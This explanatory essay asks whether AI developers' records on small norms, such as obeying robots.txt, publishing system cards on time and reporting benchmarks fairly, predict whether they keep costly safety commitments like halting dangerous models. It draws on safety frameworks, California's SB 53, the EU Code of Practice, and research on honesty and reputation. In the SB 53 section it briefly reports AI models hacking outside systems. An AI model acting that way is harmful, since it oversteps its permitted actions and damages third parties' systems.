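# Do AI developers' records on small, checkable norms predict whether they keep costly safety commitments?

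## What is being predicted, and from what?

AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have made public promises about what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The most costly is a promise not to release a model, or to stop building it, when its risks are too high and no available safeguard reduces them enough. Governments, customers and the public would like to know in advance whether a developer will keep that promise.

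Watching a developer's promise to stop is little help because the promise applies only once the developer has a dangerous model. Until then, a developer that intends to stop can look exactly like one that does not. A model dangerous enough to trigger a halt is probably also valuable enough to sell, so the developer will be most tempted to break its promise when the promise applies. Outsiders who wait until then to see whether the developer stops will find out too late to do much with the information.

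The alternative is to look at rules that developers keep or break all the time. These include not crawling web pages whose owners prohibit it, publishing safety documents on time, and reporting test scores fairly. Whether a developer's record on these rules helps predict if it will keep the promise to stop is mostly an empirical question.

### The promises and where they stand

Developers write their promises down in safety frameworks, which are their published rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and responding when they find any. The central part of a framework is the threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it requires safeguards or a halt.

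OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a typical example. It has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model at the lowest tier gives little more help than a search engine. At the middle tier, it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. At the top tier, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one or, once connected to the right equipment, can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. If the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until further measures have reduced the risk enough. OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached a tier, using test results and what the framework calls "a holistic judgment".

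When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card), which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The system card is the main public account of how the developer applied the promises in its framework to that model.

Three outside texts now underlie these documents. The oldest is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. In the full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,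 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies commit "in the extreme" "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The text also says their approaches "may evolve", as long as they give their reasons in public. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the British announcement, and added that other regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

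Some of that regulation came from California. Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noted when the state enacted it. Its heaviest duties fall on large developers, defined in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) as those with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a developer must write a framework for catastrophic risk, publish it, and comply with it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also:

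- publish a summary of its risk assessments before or at the same time as it releases a new model (a system card containing the information will do);
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to a missing document and to a breach of the framework itself, though the amount depends on severity. For a company with revenues in the billions, a fine of that size would rarely determine whether it holds back a valuable model. The law probably does more to create a public text and a legal duty than to make holding back a model cheaper than releasing it.

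SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, normally within 15 days, but most of the incidents in that definition involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The law did not cover the first cases of AI models hacking outside systems (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). California also sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues 2026) describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design and disclose their own practices, and public bodies get powers to verify what the companies claim. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

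The European Union's counterpart is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), they become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones.

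The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains a broader promise to stop than the Seoul one. Signatories will proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its "systemic" (large-scale) risks are acceptable. For the most serious of these risks, they must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also give the EU's AI Office a full report on each model by the time it goes on the market, though the office can allow up to 15 more business days if the signatory is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Often, therefore, only the AI Office can check whether a developer met the European deadline, whereas anyone can check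 California's online.

A separate chapter on copyright commits signatories to follow robots.txt, a text file that lists which of a website's pages automated programs may fetch. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and others signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it accepted the Code's most demanding commitment but not the one to follow robots.txt.

In all of these arrangements, the developer sets its own thresholds and makes the first, often the only, judgment about whether a model has crossed them. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, objects that companies that write their own rules and judge their own performance will predictably be lenient with themselves, and alleges that several already have. Whether or not the allegations are true, the arrangement complicates what is being predicted, because a developer can revise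 a promise as well as break it, changing the text so that conduct it once forbade is no longer a breach. The Seoul commitments and SB 53 both permit this if the developer explains the change. If a company deletes its promise to halt a month before the promise would have come due, it hasn't broken the promise, but outsiders who were relying on a halt still don't get one.

### Small observable norms and costly commitments

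A **small observable norm** is a rule whose breach does little harm by itself and which outsiders can check at low cost. Three examples will recur:

- obeying robots.txt;
- publishing safety documents, such as system cards, when they are due;
- reporting benchmark scores (results on standard tests of ability) fairly, so that a comparison with a rival's model compares like with like.

A **costly commitment** is a promise that a developer can keep only by giving up serious money, time or competitive position. The obvious case is a promise to withhold a model that crosses a threshold. Other examples are promises to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against capable thieves, and to give independent evaluators proper access to a model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

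The definition of a small norm covers how easily outsiders can check whether a developer follows it, but not how much the developer gives up by following it. People easily confuse the two because many small norms happen to be both easy to check and easy to follow.

| | Cheap for outsiders to check | Hard for outsiders to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cheap for the developer to keep** | Publishing a finished system card on release day | Sending California the regular summary of risks from a model's internal use, which the state keeps confidential |
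| **Possibly expensive for the developer to keep** | Obeying robots.txt on sites whose text is valuable for training | Halting work on a dangerous model that nobody outside has seen |

A site owner can easily check whether crawlers obey robots.txt by comparing the file with the server's log, which records what each visitor fetched and the name it gave, at least when visitors identify themselves honestly. But a developer that respects the file may have to give up training data that a less scrupulous competitor collects. By contrast, a developer gives up almost nothing by posting a finished system card on time, because the tests are over and the document is written.

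The word "finished" matters because tests may still be running on launch day. The developer must then delay the launch, publish something thin or publish late, and the same norm becomes costly. A rule's place in the table therefore depends partly on the circumstances in which the developer has to keep it.

A norm's placement affects how much one can infer from a developer's record on it. A developer that would abandon any promise once it began to hurt has no reason to break a rule that requires no sacrifice, so its clean record on such rules would look the same as anyone else's. Keeping a rule that does require a sacrifice is better evidence. The costly commitments themselves tend to sit toward the bottom right. For instance, outsiders can see that a developer has released a model, but they usually cannot see whether the model was over the threshold.

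### What it means for one thing to predict another

Suppose a neighbour asks to borrow a large sum of money, and the only thing you know about him is whether he brought back your ladder on the day he said he would. Suppose also that you somehow have records on a hundred earlier borrowers like him. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Repaid the loan | Did not repay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Returned the ladder on time** | 72 | 12 |
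| **Returned it late** | 8 | 8 |

The **base rate** is how common the outcome is before you look at any particular evidence. Here 80 of the 100 repaid, so your best estimate before considering the ladder is an 80% chance of repayment.

**Predictive validity** is how strongly the earlier measure is associated with the later outcome. Researchers usually give it as a correlation, a number from -1 to 1, where 0 means no association and 1 means the two always go together. In this table it is about 0.33, so the two are associated, but many individual borrowers don't fit the pattern.

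The **likelihood ratio** is the probability of a piece of evidence if the outcome will be good, divided by its probability if the outcome will be bad. Of the people who repaid, 90% had returned the ladder on time, compared with 60% of those who didn't repay. The ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, for a ladder returned on time and 10/40, or 0.25, for a late one. A ratio above 1 makes it more likely that the neighbour will repay, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference.

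Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the updated odds. The base rate gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, that he will repay. Returning the ladder on time raises them to 6 to 1, or about 86%, while returning it late lowers them to 1 to 1, or 50%. The on-time return moves the estimate by only 6 points, compared with 30 for the late one, because most people return ladders on time, including most of those who do not repay loans.

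The base rate matters as much as the evidence. If only 20 of every 100 such borrowers repaid, a ladder returned on time, with the same ratio of 1.5, would raise the estimate to about 27%.

Nobody has a table like this one for AI developers. Sixteen companies signed at Seoul, so the table would have very few cases even if all their costly commitments had already come due. Much of the relevant evidence therefore has to come from people, ordinary firms and regulated industries. These provide far more cases, but their resemblance to AI developers is open to dispute.

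### A weak claim and a strong one

People who think small things predict large ones may mean either of two claims. The **weak form** is that a bad record on small norms is a reason to look closer at a developer, and the **strong form** is that a good record is a reason to trust one.

The weak and strong forms are linked, because if a late ladder counts against a borrower at all, a punctual one must count at least slightly in his favour. But they can differ a great deal in strength, and they lead to different actions. Someone who acts on the weak form inspects the people with late ladders. In the invented table, half of those people repaid their loans anyway, and a check on them would have found nothing wrong, which is tolerable if checks take little effort. Someone who acts on the strong form checks less, or lends more, when the ladder comes back on time. Of the 20 people who did not repay,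 12 had returned the ladder on time, and this lender would have trusted all of them. With a dangerous model, trusting wrongly could do very great harm.

The two forms also need different evidence. If companies caught in serious misconduct had earlier committed more small violations than other companies, that supports the weak form. It supports the strong form much less, because the strong form depends on how many of the serious offenders had clean records on small norms.

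## Why might small compliance reveal anything about large compliance?

A neighbor's late return of a borrowed ladder is evidence about whether they would repay a loan only if something connects the two, such as carelessness or a habit of taking advantage of people. Similarly, a company whose crawlers ignore robots.txt might break its promise to halt a dangerous model for the same reason. But its managers might instead think robots.txt is a silly convention and take dangerous models very seriously.

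### Character and culture

The simplest possible connection is that some people keep rules because they are rules. They don't decide afresh each time whether a promise is worth keeping, so they return a borrowed ladder and repay a loan out of the same habit. An outsider who sees this habit in small, frequent cases can then predict what such people will do in the rare case where keeping a promise requires a large sacrifice. Psychologists have a good deal of data on how many people are like this.

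For a company to have a habit of keeping or ignoring rules, many employees have to share it, and they learn it through ordinary management. Suppose an engineer points out that a crawler is ignoring robots.txt, and her manager tells her to leave it alone because the data is useful. She and the colleagues she tells learn what the company does when a rule gets in the way. Some of those who mind will leave, and those who don't mind will tend to get the senior jobs. If a safety team later finds that a model is over a threshold, it will report to these senior people.

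The economics paper *Monitoring and Reputation* (1991) makes a similar argument about borrowers. New firms borrow from banks, which monitor them, and may later issue debt directly to investors, who don't. The credit record a firm builds while a bank monitors it helps predict how it will behave once nobody does. Outsiders would like to use a developer's record in much the same way, to predict conduct they can't observe. However, the borrower faces a similar temptation in both periods, to gamble with a lender's money, while a developer's small norms and its promise to halt have less in common. Its staff might sincerely believe that training on any public web page is legitimate, and feel quite differently about releasing a model that could help someone make a weapon.

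### Brown M&M's

A company can also break a promise without meaning to, because nobody read the document or the person responsible left. To halt a dangerous model, somebody has to run the right tests on the right version, compare the results with the threshold, and reach a person with the authority to stop the release in time. A company that can't get a finished document online by the due date may not manage this either, even if it intends to.

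The usual illustration comes from the rock band Van Halen, whose contract required a bowl of M&M's backstage with all the brown ones removed. Snopes' *Did Van Halen's Concert Contract Require the Removal of Brown M&Ms?* (2001) reproduces singer David Lee Roth's explanation from his 1997 autobiography. The band took nine trucks of equipment to venues that were used to three at most, and technical mistakes, such as girders too weak for the load, could be life-threatening. So the band hid the M&M's clause among the technical requirements. If Roth found a brown M&M, he concluded that the promoter hadn't read the contract and had the whole production checked.

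The brown M&M's clause tests attention rather than honesty, since nobody gains much by leaving the brown ones in. The test also depends on the clause being pointless. A caterer would have no other reason to remove the brown ones, so if they are missing, somebody must have known about the clause. *Reading the Room* (2026) relies on the same property to study how language models learn norms. Its 48 norms are arbitrary and unlikely to appear in training data, so a model that follows one must have learned it from the simulated community around it. Small norms for AI developers are rarely so pointless. A system card also publicizes the model, so a company might publish one promptly even if nobody there had looked at the safety framework in months.

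Roth's story is probably not true as he told it. Smithsonian magazine's *Why Did Van Halen Demand Concert Venues Remove Brown M&M's* found press reports of the clause from as early as May 1980, and venues were soon giving interviews about their efforts to comply. From then on, a promoter could get the M&M's right without reading the contract. As the blog post *It only works if you don't tell them* (2010) puts it, compliance then showed only a willingness to humour the band. The contract's requirements also ran to 53 pages, and different people at a venue handle the food and the electrical work. Roth said the clause was in the technical part, but the 1982 copy that Snopes reproduces lists it under "Munchies". Snopes accepts his explanation anyway, while Smithsonian magazine concludes, more convincingly, that the clause was marketing.

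Roth's main example is a show in Pueblo, Colorado, where he found brown M&M's and did $12,000 of damage to the dressing room. The stage also sank through a new floor, at a cost of another $80,000, because nobody had checked the weight requirements. The promoter's memoir, excerpted in Tone Deaf's *Van Halen's No Brown M&Ms Rider Explained in Promoter's Memoir*, confirms the M&M's and the wrecked dressing room. But this is one case, and Roth chose it. To calculate a likelihood ratio, you would also need to know how often the stage failed at venues that got the M&M's right, and how often nothing went wrong at venues that didn't.

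Compliance with a small requirement can still reveal something about compliance with a large one if the same people handle both and don't know which is the test. At an AI developer, the people who write the system card probably work closely with those who test for dangerous abilities, so a late or careless card may well be evidence of how the company applies its framework. The engineers who run the crawler may not be involved in either the card or the testing.

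### Silly rules and the people who enforce them

A developer might also keep its promises because somebody will punish it if it doesn't. In that case, its record on small norms is mostly evidence about the enforcers.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, built a model of how this could work. They call a rule "important" if obeying it directly benefits someone else, and "silly" if it doesn't. Their example of silly rules comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men put only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke, although neither practice seems to improve the arrows. The others mock the one man who makes overlong arrows with bright feathers.

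Each simulated group has 100 members. Some always punish rule-breaking they witness, and the rest never do. In each round the computer pairs the members and makes one of each pair the victim and the other the bystander. An outsider then breaks a rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses, but both members still find out whether the bystander was a punisher. Punishers lose a small amount in every round to signal that they are punishers.

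Members don't know how many punishers are in their group. They estimate the share from what they have seen, and leave for good once membership no longer seems worthwhile. Ignoring the signalling cost, membership is worthwhile if more than half of the group are punishers.

Silly rules give members extra chances to observe each other when little is at stake. In one simulated experiment, 60% of each group were punishers, so members did better to stay. Members started with the correct estimate of 60%, but the modellers made them hold it as weakly as if it rested on two observations instead of fifty. Meeting a single non-punisher would cut that estimate to 40%, compared with 59% if it rested on fifty observations. With few silly rules, even the groups that survived lost most of their members before stabilising. With nine encounters involving silly rules for every important one, and a low signalling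 cost, about 75% of groups survived 250 time steps, with 50 members on average.

When the true share of punishers was cut to 40%, members did better to leave, and groups with many silly rules broke up faster. Silly rules were a burden only where members already knew the share of punishers or where signalling reduced payoffs too much. When signalling reduced payoffs by 0.02 per round, stable groups with many silly rules soon collapsed.

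*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which agents had to learn everything by trial and error, including how to punish. Eight agents at a time moved around a two-dimensional world eating berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries were poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent ate one, any berries it ate were worth only 1 point each, and the delay made it very hard for the agent to learn that pink berries caused the harm. Agents could also zap each other with a beam, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

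The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the second, pink berries were taboo, and an agent that ate one appeared a different colour to the other agents, who could then earn 15 points by zapping it. In the third, a harmless berry was taboo as well.

The agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. They learned to avoid it with one taboo, and learned faster when the pointless second taboo was added. For part of the middle of training, groups with two taboos earned more in total than any others, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. The second taboo gave agents more offenders to practise punishing, and once they punished reliably, everyone had a clear reason to stop eating pink berries.

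Skill at enforcement carried over from one rule to another. Agents chase and zap an offender in the same way whatever the offence, but they have to learn to recognise each forbidden berry separately. These results therefore support the narrow idea that a group that reliably enforces its trivial rules can probably enforce its serious ones too, but not the broader idea that an agent that obeys one rule will obey the next.

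For AI developers, this helps only if the same people enforce both kinds of rule, as California's Attorney General does under SB 53. If the office pursued companies for late documents, everyone would learn something about its willingness to pursue more serious violations. But website owners who catch a crawler ignoring robots.txt have no say in whether a company releases a model. A willing enforcer also needs penalties large enough to deter. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, a punisher's presence always prevents the offence, whereas California's fines are probably too small to stop a company from releasing a valuable model.

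### Saving a reputation for when it matters

The reasoning so far applies to a developer that is not trying to impress anyone. If a developer knows that outsiders use its record on small norms to decide how far to trust it, it has a reason to keep that record clean whether or not it intends to keep its costly commitments later.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed how someone decides whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. An adviser, for example, may be either a friend or an enemy posing as one. The enemy has to give accurate advice to look like a friend, and each good tip raises the listener's trust. A damaging lie will probably work only once, because it reveals the enemy's motives. The enemy therefore tells the truth while little depends on it, and its record is at its best just before it lies, when the stakes are so high that one successful deception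 is worth more than everything it could still gain from being trusted.

Axelrod pointed out in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* that governments face a similar choice with double agents and cracked codes. Using one may expose it, so a government has to decide whether to risk it now or save it for something more important. An observer would see a long quiet period from an adversary that was waiting.

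Starting with small stakes and raising them might expose a biased partner, but whether it does depends on the details. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a case in which the person receiving advice may be secretly biased, such as a retailer who takes price recommendations from a manufacturer but may want something different. If she acts on her bias, the adviser finds out and she gets no more useful information. When the possible conflict is large, the best arrangement for both sides starts with small stakes and increases them. But the small early stakes mostly keep a biased person behaving well, because she has so much to gain later. She does reveal her bias with some probability in each round, so a clean record slowly earns trust. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow.

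Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) describes an arrangement that sorts people better. Two partners, each unsure whether the other is trustworthy, jointly choose how much is at stake as their partnership goes on, and either can betray the other at any time. In the most efficient arrangements, the stakes generally start small and grow, and trustworthy and untrustworthy partners separate quickly. Two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at the start. Partners separate less quickly in Watson's earlier *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999), where the plan also has to survive their chances to renegotiate it.

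A hypothetical example shows why it matters how fast the stakes rise. Suppose a dishonest partner can steal whatever is at stake, which is now $100, and each year there is a 20% chance that the partnership will end before he gets another opportunity. If the stakes rise by 10% a year, waiting a year gives him an 80% chance at $110, which is worth $88 on average. Unless he earns more than $12 in the meantime by cooperating, he will take the $100 now, and his partner will learn that he is dishonest after losing only $100. If the stakes are about to rise tenfold, waiting is worth $800 on average, so he will stay honest for another year.

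AI developers seem closer to the tenfold case. Some promises, such as giving outside evaluators proper access, cost more than posting a finished system card and less than holding back the best model, but there aren't enough of them for the stakes to rise gradually. Watson's partners also decide together how fast the stakes grow, whereas governments and customers can't decide when a developer will first have a model that is both dangerous and valuable.

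### Moral licensing

The psychological theory of **moral licensing** suggests that good behaviour in small things can make bad behaviour more likely, even without any plan to deceive. People who have done something good then behave worse because they feel they have earned the right to. In the original experiment, from 2001, participants who had chosen a Black applicant for one job were then more likely to recommend a White applicant for another. If developers worked like this, a team that was proud of publishing its safety documents on time might feel entitled to be less careful with the next model.

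The evidence for the theory is much weaker than it once looked. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier meta-analysis put the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 59% of the time a randomly chosen person who had just done a good deed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who hadn't. But a meta-analysis can only combine the studies that are available, and researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

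Donnelly and colleagues therefore drew studies at random from the literature and reran them with samples two and a half times as large. They ended up with 25 findings.

| | Original studies | Repeated studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good deed led to worse behaviour (licensing) | 73% | 8% |
| Good deed led to better behaviour (consistency) | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

Consistency, which would support using small norms as evidence about large ones, was more common than licensing. But by far the most common result was that the first act had no detectable effect on the second.

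Moral licensing may be real in some settings. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The effect was 0.65 standard deviations when other people were watching and 0.13 when they weren't. Correcting for publication bias reduced these figures to 0.51 and -0.01. Donnelly and colleagues did all their replications online, where participants probably felt less observed, so the two results may be compatible.

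AI developers do act in front of an audience. But if people behave worse after a good deed only when somebody saw it, they seem to be exploiting their reputation more than relying on a private sense of moral credit, which is closer to Sobel's enemy than to the original licensing theory. Generalizing from a participant in a single short experiment to a company deciding whether to release a model is also a large leap, so licensing probably deserves little weight here.

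Cost is one of many conditions that researchers have proposed to explain when licensing occurs. A 2012 experiment suggested that people who do a good deed at no cost to themselves tend towards licensing, while those who make a sacrifice tend towards consistency. Donnelly and colleagues caution that nobody understands the conditions well. But cost also deserves attention for a separate reason that doesn't depend on psychology.

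### Putting a price on each promise

Suppose there are only two types of developer. A sincere developer always keeps its promises. An opportunist keeps a promise only if doing so means giving up less than V, the value it places on its reputation. Let V be 10 in arbitrary units, and suppose breaking any promise would destroy the developer's reputation.

| | Cost of keeping it | Sincere developer | Opportunist (V = 10) |
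| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posting a finished system card on time | 1 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Not crawling a valuable site that robots.txt closes off | 12 | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| Halting a dangerous model | 100 | Keeps it | Breaks it |

Both types post the system card, so the likelihood ratio for a punctual card is exactly 1, and an observer who sees one learns nothing. The robots.txt norm separates the two types completely because keeping it costs 12, which is more than an opportunist's reputation is worth. Anyone who obeys it is sincere and will also halt.

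In the model, neither type of developer would ever fail to post the card, so an observer who sees one fail has to give up one of the model's assumptions. The natural one to give up is that all opportunists have the same V. Suppose instead that one opportunist in ten values its reputation at only 0.5, and that the observer starts out thinking a developer is equally likely to be sincere or an opportunist.

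A missing card now shows that the developer is an opportunist, because sincere developers always post one. A punctual card has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and raises the probability that the developer is sincere from 50% to 53%. A long clean record is no better than a short one, because the nine in ten opportunists who post the first card also post the hundredth. After a hundred punctual cards the estimate is still 53%. Breaking an easy norm can therefore be strong evidence about a developer, even though keeping it provides almost no evidence. This result supports the weak form of the claim over the strong one.

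A missing card is weaker evidence if sincere developers sometimes have accidents. Suppose that any developer that means to post its card fails to do so 5% of the time. A missing card then lowers the probability of sincerity from 50% to 26%, rather than to zero. If the accident rate is 20%, the probability falls only to 42%. Repeated breaches are much stronger evidence, at least if accidents are independent of each other. With the 5% accident rate, two missing cards in a row lower the probability to about 2%.

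Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) found a related problem in a more general model of promises. When a player keeps its word, observers become more confident that it is honest. But if it has to make announcements before it knows what will be feasible, its reputation may decline on average even if it keeps every promise it can. A developer is in roughly this position if it promises a document for launch day and then finds that the tests will take another week.

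Accidental breaches can still help predict whether a developer will halt. A developer that misses a deadline through disorganisation might also fail to notice that a model is over its threshold. An observer who cares more about the outcome than the motive should count such a breach against the developer, as Roth claimed to do with the M&M's.

The model also assumes that a developer has a single reputation with a single value. But a developer may care very little what website owners think of it and a great deal what governments think. If it ignores robots.txt, that may show only that it values its reputation among website owners less than their text, which is weak evidence of what it would do if its standing with governments were at risk.

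Outsiders also don't know V, the value an opportunist places on its reputation. An opportunist with a V of 50 will obey the norm that costs 12 but break the promise that costs 100. A norm can expose only opportunists whose V is lower than the cost of obeying it. An opportunist with a V of 200 would keep even the promise to halt, and for most purposes its selfish motive wouldn't matter.

V can also change after the record is complete. If regulators or customers start to reward a clean record, V rises and more opportunists will find it worthwhile to obey the small norms. V falls if a developer is running out of money, or if it expects its next model to put it so far ahead that it no longer needs anyone's trust. A developer might easily come to expect such a lead just as its promise to halt comes due.

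## Does honesty in small things predict honesty in large things among people?

If some people keep rules out of habit, a person who cheats in one small situation should be more likely than others to cheat in the next. Psychologists have been testing this idea for about a century, and many concluded from the first large study that it was mostly wrong.

### Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren

Between 1925 and 1930 Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist, ran the Character Education Inquiry, a study of American schoolchildren that John D. Rockefeller funded. Fairchild (2006) describes their methods in detail. For the part on deceit they tested 10,865 pupils, for about four hours each on average. They wanted every test to look like an ordinary lesson or game, so that the children wouldn't suspect anything. Three of the tests give the flavour:

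- Pupils took a vocabulary test, and the researchers secretly copied the answers. At a later lesson the pupils got their papers back with an answer key and marked their own work. Any answer that differed from the copy was one the child had changed.
- Pupils tried to complete a puzzle with their eyes shut. In one version, a child who didn't peek had 1 chance in 4,096 of succeeding three times in a row.
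- Each pupil received a numbered box of puzzles with a dime in it, which seemed to belong to a puzzle that nobody had asked them to solve. The researchers checked which boxes came back without the dime.

Other tests covered athletic contests, party games and homework. The researchers also asked the children whether they had cheated, so those who had cheated could either admit it or lie.

The correlation between a child's honesty in any two of these situations was about 0.2. If both measures follow a bell curve, a child who is more honest than average in one situation has about a 56% chance of being more honest than average in the other, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn separate habits for separate situations, and that honesty is not a single trait. May told a conference in 1928 that habits "transfer only to situations that have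 elements in common".

The situation mattered a great deal. In one of May's early trials, with 245 pupils in Manhattan, 3% cheated while teachers were watching closely, Time magazine reported. Yet *The Child Who Cheats* (Dawson, 1985) reports that only 6% of children never cheated over the whole study. So most of the children cheated in some conditions but not in others.

If May was right, how well a developer's record on robots.txt predicts whether it will keep its promise to halt depends on how much the two situations have in common.

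### What averaging adds

Roger Burton reconsidered the same question in 1963 and argued for a more general tendency towards honesty. In 1979 Seymour Epstein argued more broadly that psychologists kept finding low correlations because a single act is a poor measure of a person. A child who didn't change any answers may have been honest, confident of the answers, or sitting too close to the examiner to cheat. If you average many acts, these accidents tend to cancel out, and whatever is stable about the child becomes easier to see.

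The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. If any two acts correlate at r, and you average k of them, the reliability of the average is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability here is the expected correlation between the average of these k acts and the average of k other acts of the same sort. With r = 0.2 and ten acts, it is 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71. Hartshorne and May's figure of 0.2 is therefore compatible with fairly large and stable differences between children.

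This is a good reply to the claim that honesty doesn't exist as a trait. But it helps less with AI developers, because the formula predicts one average from another, and a developer may have to act on a promise to halt only once or twice. For predicting a single further act, the relevant number is instead the square root of the product of r and the reliability.

| Small acts averaged | Correlation with the average of as many other acts | Correlation with one further act |
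| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

However long the record gets, the last column never passes 0.45, because the further act is as noisy as any other. At 0.45, someone with a better record than average will behave better than average next time about 65% of the time. That is a real improvement on 56%, but not enough to rely on heavily. Kennaway (1998), in *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction*, calculated that getting even this above-or-below-average judgment right 95% of the time requires a correlation of about 0.99.

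Psychologists seem to have more or less settled their debate over whether traits predict behavior. According to *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, both sides were right. Traits predict very well how a person typically acts over long periods, but rather poorly what the person does at a given moment.

The table also assumes that the further act resembles the earlier ones as much as the earlier ones resemble each other. Philosophers who write about character distinguish stability from consistency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) explains. Stability means acting the same way when the same situation recurs, such as eating moderately every time you go to a restaurant. Consistency means acting the same way across different situations, such as eating and drinking moderately. Gilbert Harman and John Doris, who did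 most to revive the sceptical view, accept that people are stable but doubt that most are consistent.

Averaging over many repetitions of one situation measures stability, which an observer can easily mistake for consistency across situations. Suppose (with invented numbers) that ten instances of obeying one norm correlate with each other at 0.5, but each correlates with keeping the costly promise at only 0.1. Their average is a very reliable measure, but it correlates with keeping the promise at only 0.13, and a thousand more instances would raise that only to 0.14. If the ten instances instead came from ten very different norms, and correlated at 0.1 both with each other and with keeping the promise, their average would correlate with keeping the promise at 0.23. So an observer trying to predict a developer's conduct would probably learn more by checking unrelated norms than by collecting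 further instances of the same breach.

In reply to Harman and Doris, Rachana Kamtekar argues that virtuous people are consistent by their own values and goals, so someone can look erratic to outsiders while following a pattern that makes sense to her. An observer who counts breaches of rules that the person never accepted will therefore measure disagreement as well as dishonesty.

### Asking people whether they steal

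Employers want to know which applicants will steal from them. Integrity tests, which grew out of the polygraph industry in the 1960s and 1970s, are questionnaires meant to identify them. The psychologist Paul Sackett divides these tests into three types in *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*.

Overt tests include direct questions about how common and easy theft is, how severely employers should punish it, and sometimes what the applicant has stolen. Personality-based tests cover traits such as dependability, thrill-seeking and trouble with authority. The third type disguises its purpose. In one item, applicants read that American cars have become more reliable and then choose a reason. They can answer that carmakers used to know less about building reliable cars, or that carmakers used to build bad cars on purpose to sell repair parts. People prone to misconduct are supposed to prefer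 the second answer because they more readily see bad motives in others.

These tests ask people about their attitudes and, at most, what they have done, rather than observing small acts of honesty. But they have produced far more data than any other method, and the dispute over those data is instructive.

In *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt combined 665 correlations covering more than 576,000 data points. They estimated that integrity tests predict supervisors' ratings of job performance with a validity of 0.41, which is high for a questionnaire. They also found that the tests predict disruptive behaviour in general, including absence and disciplinary problems, better than they predict theft alone.

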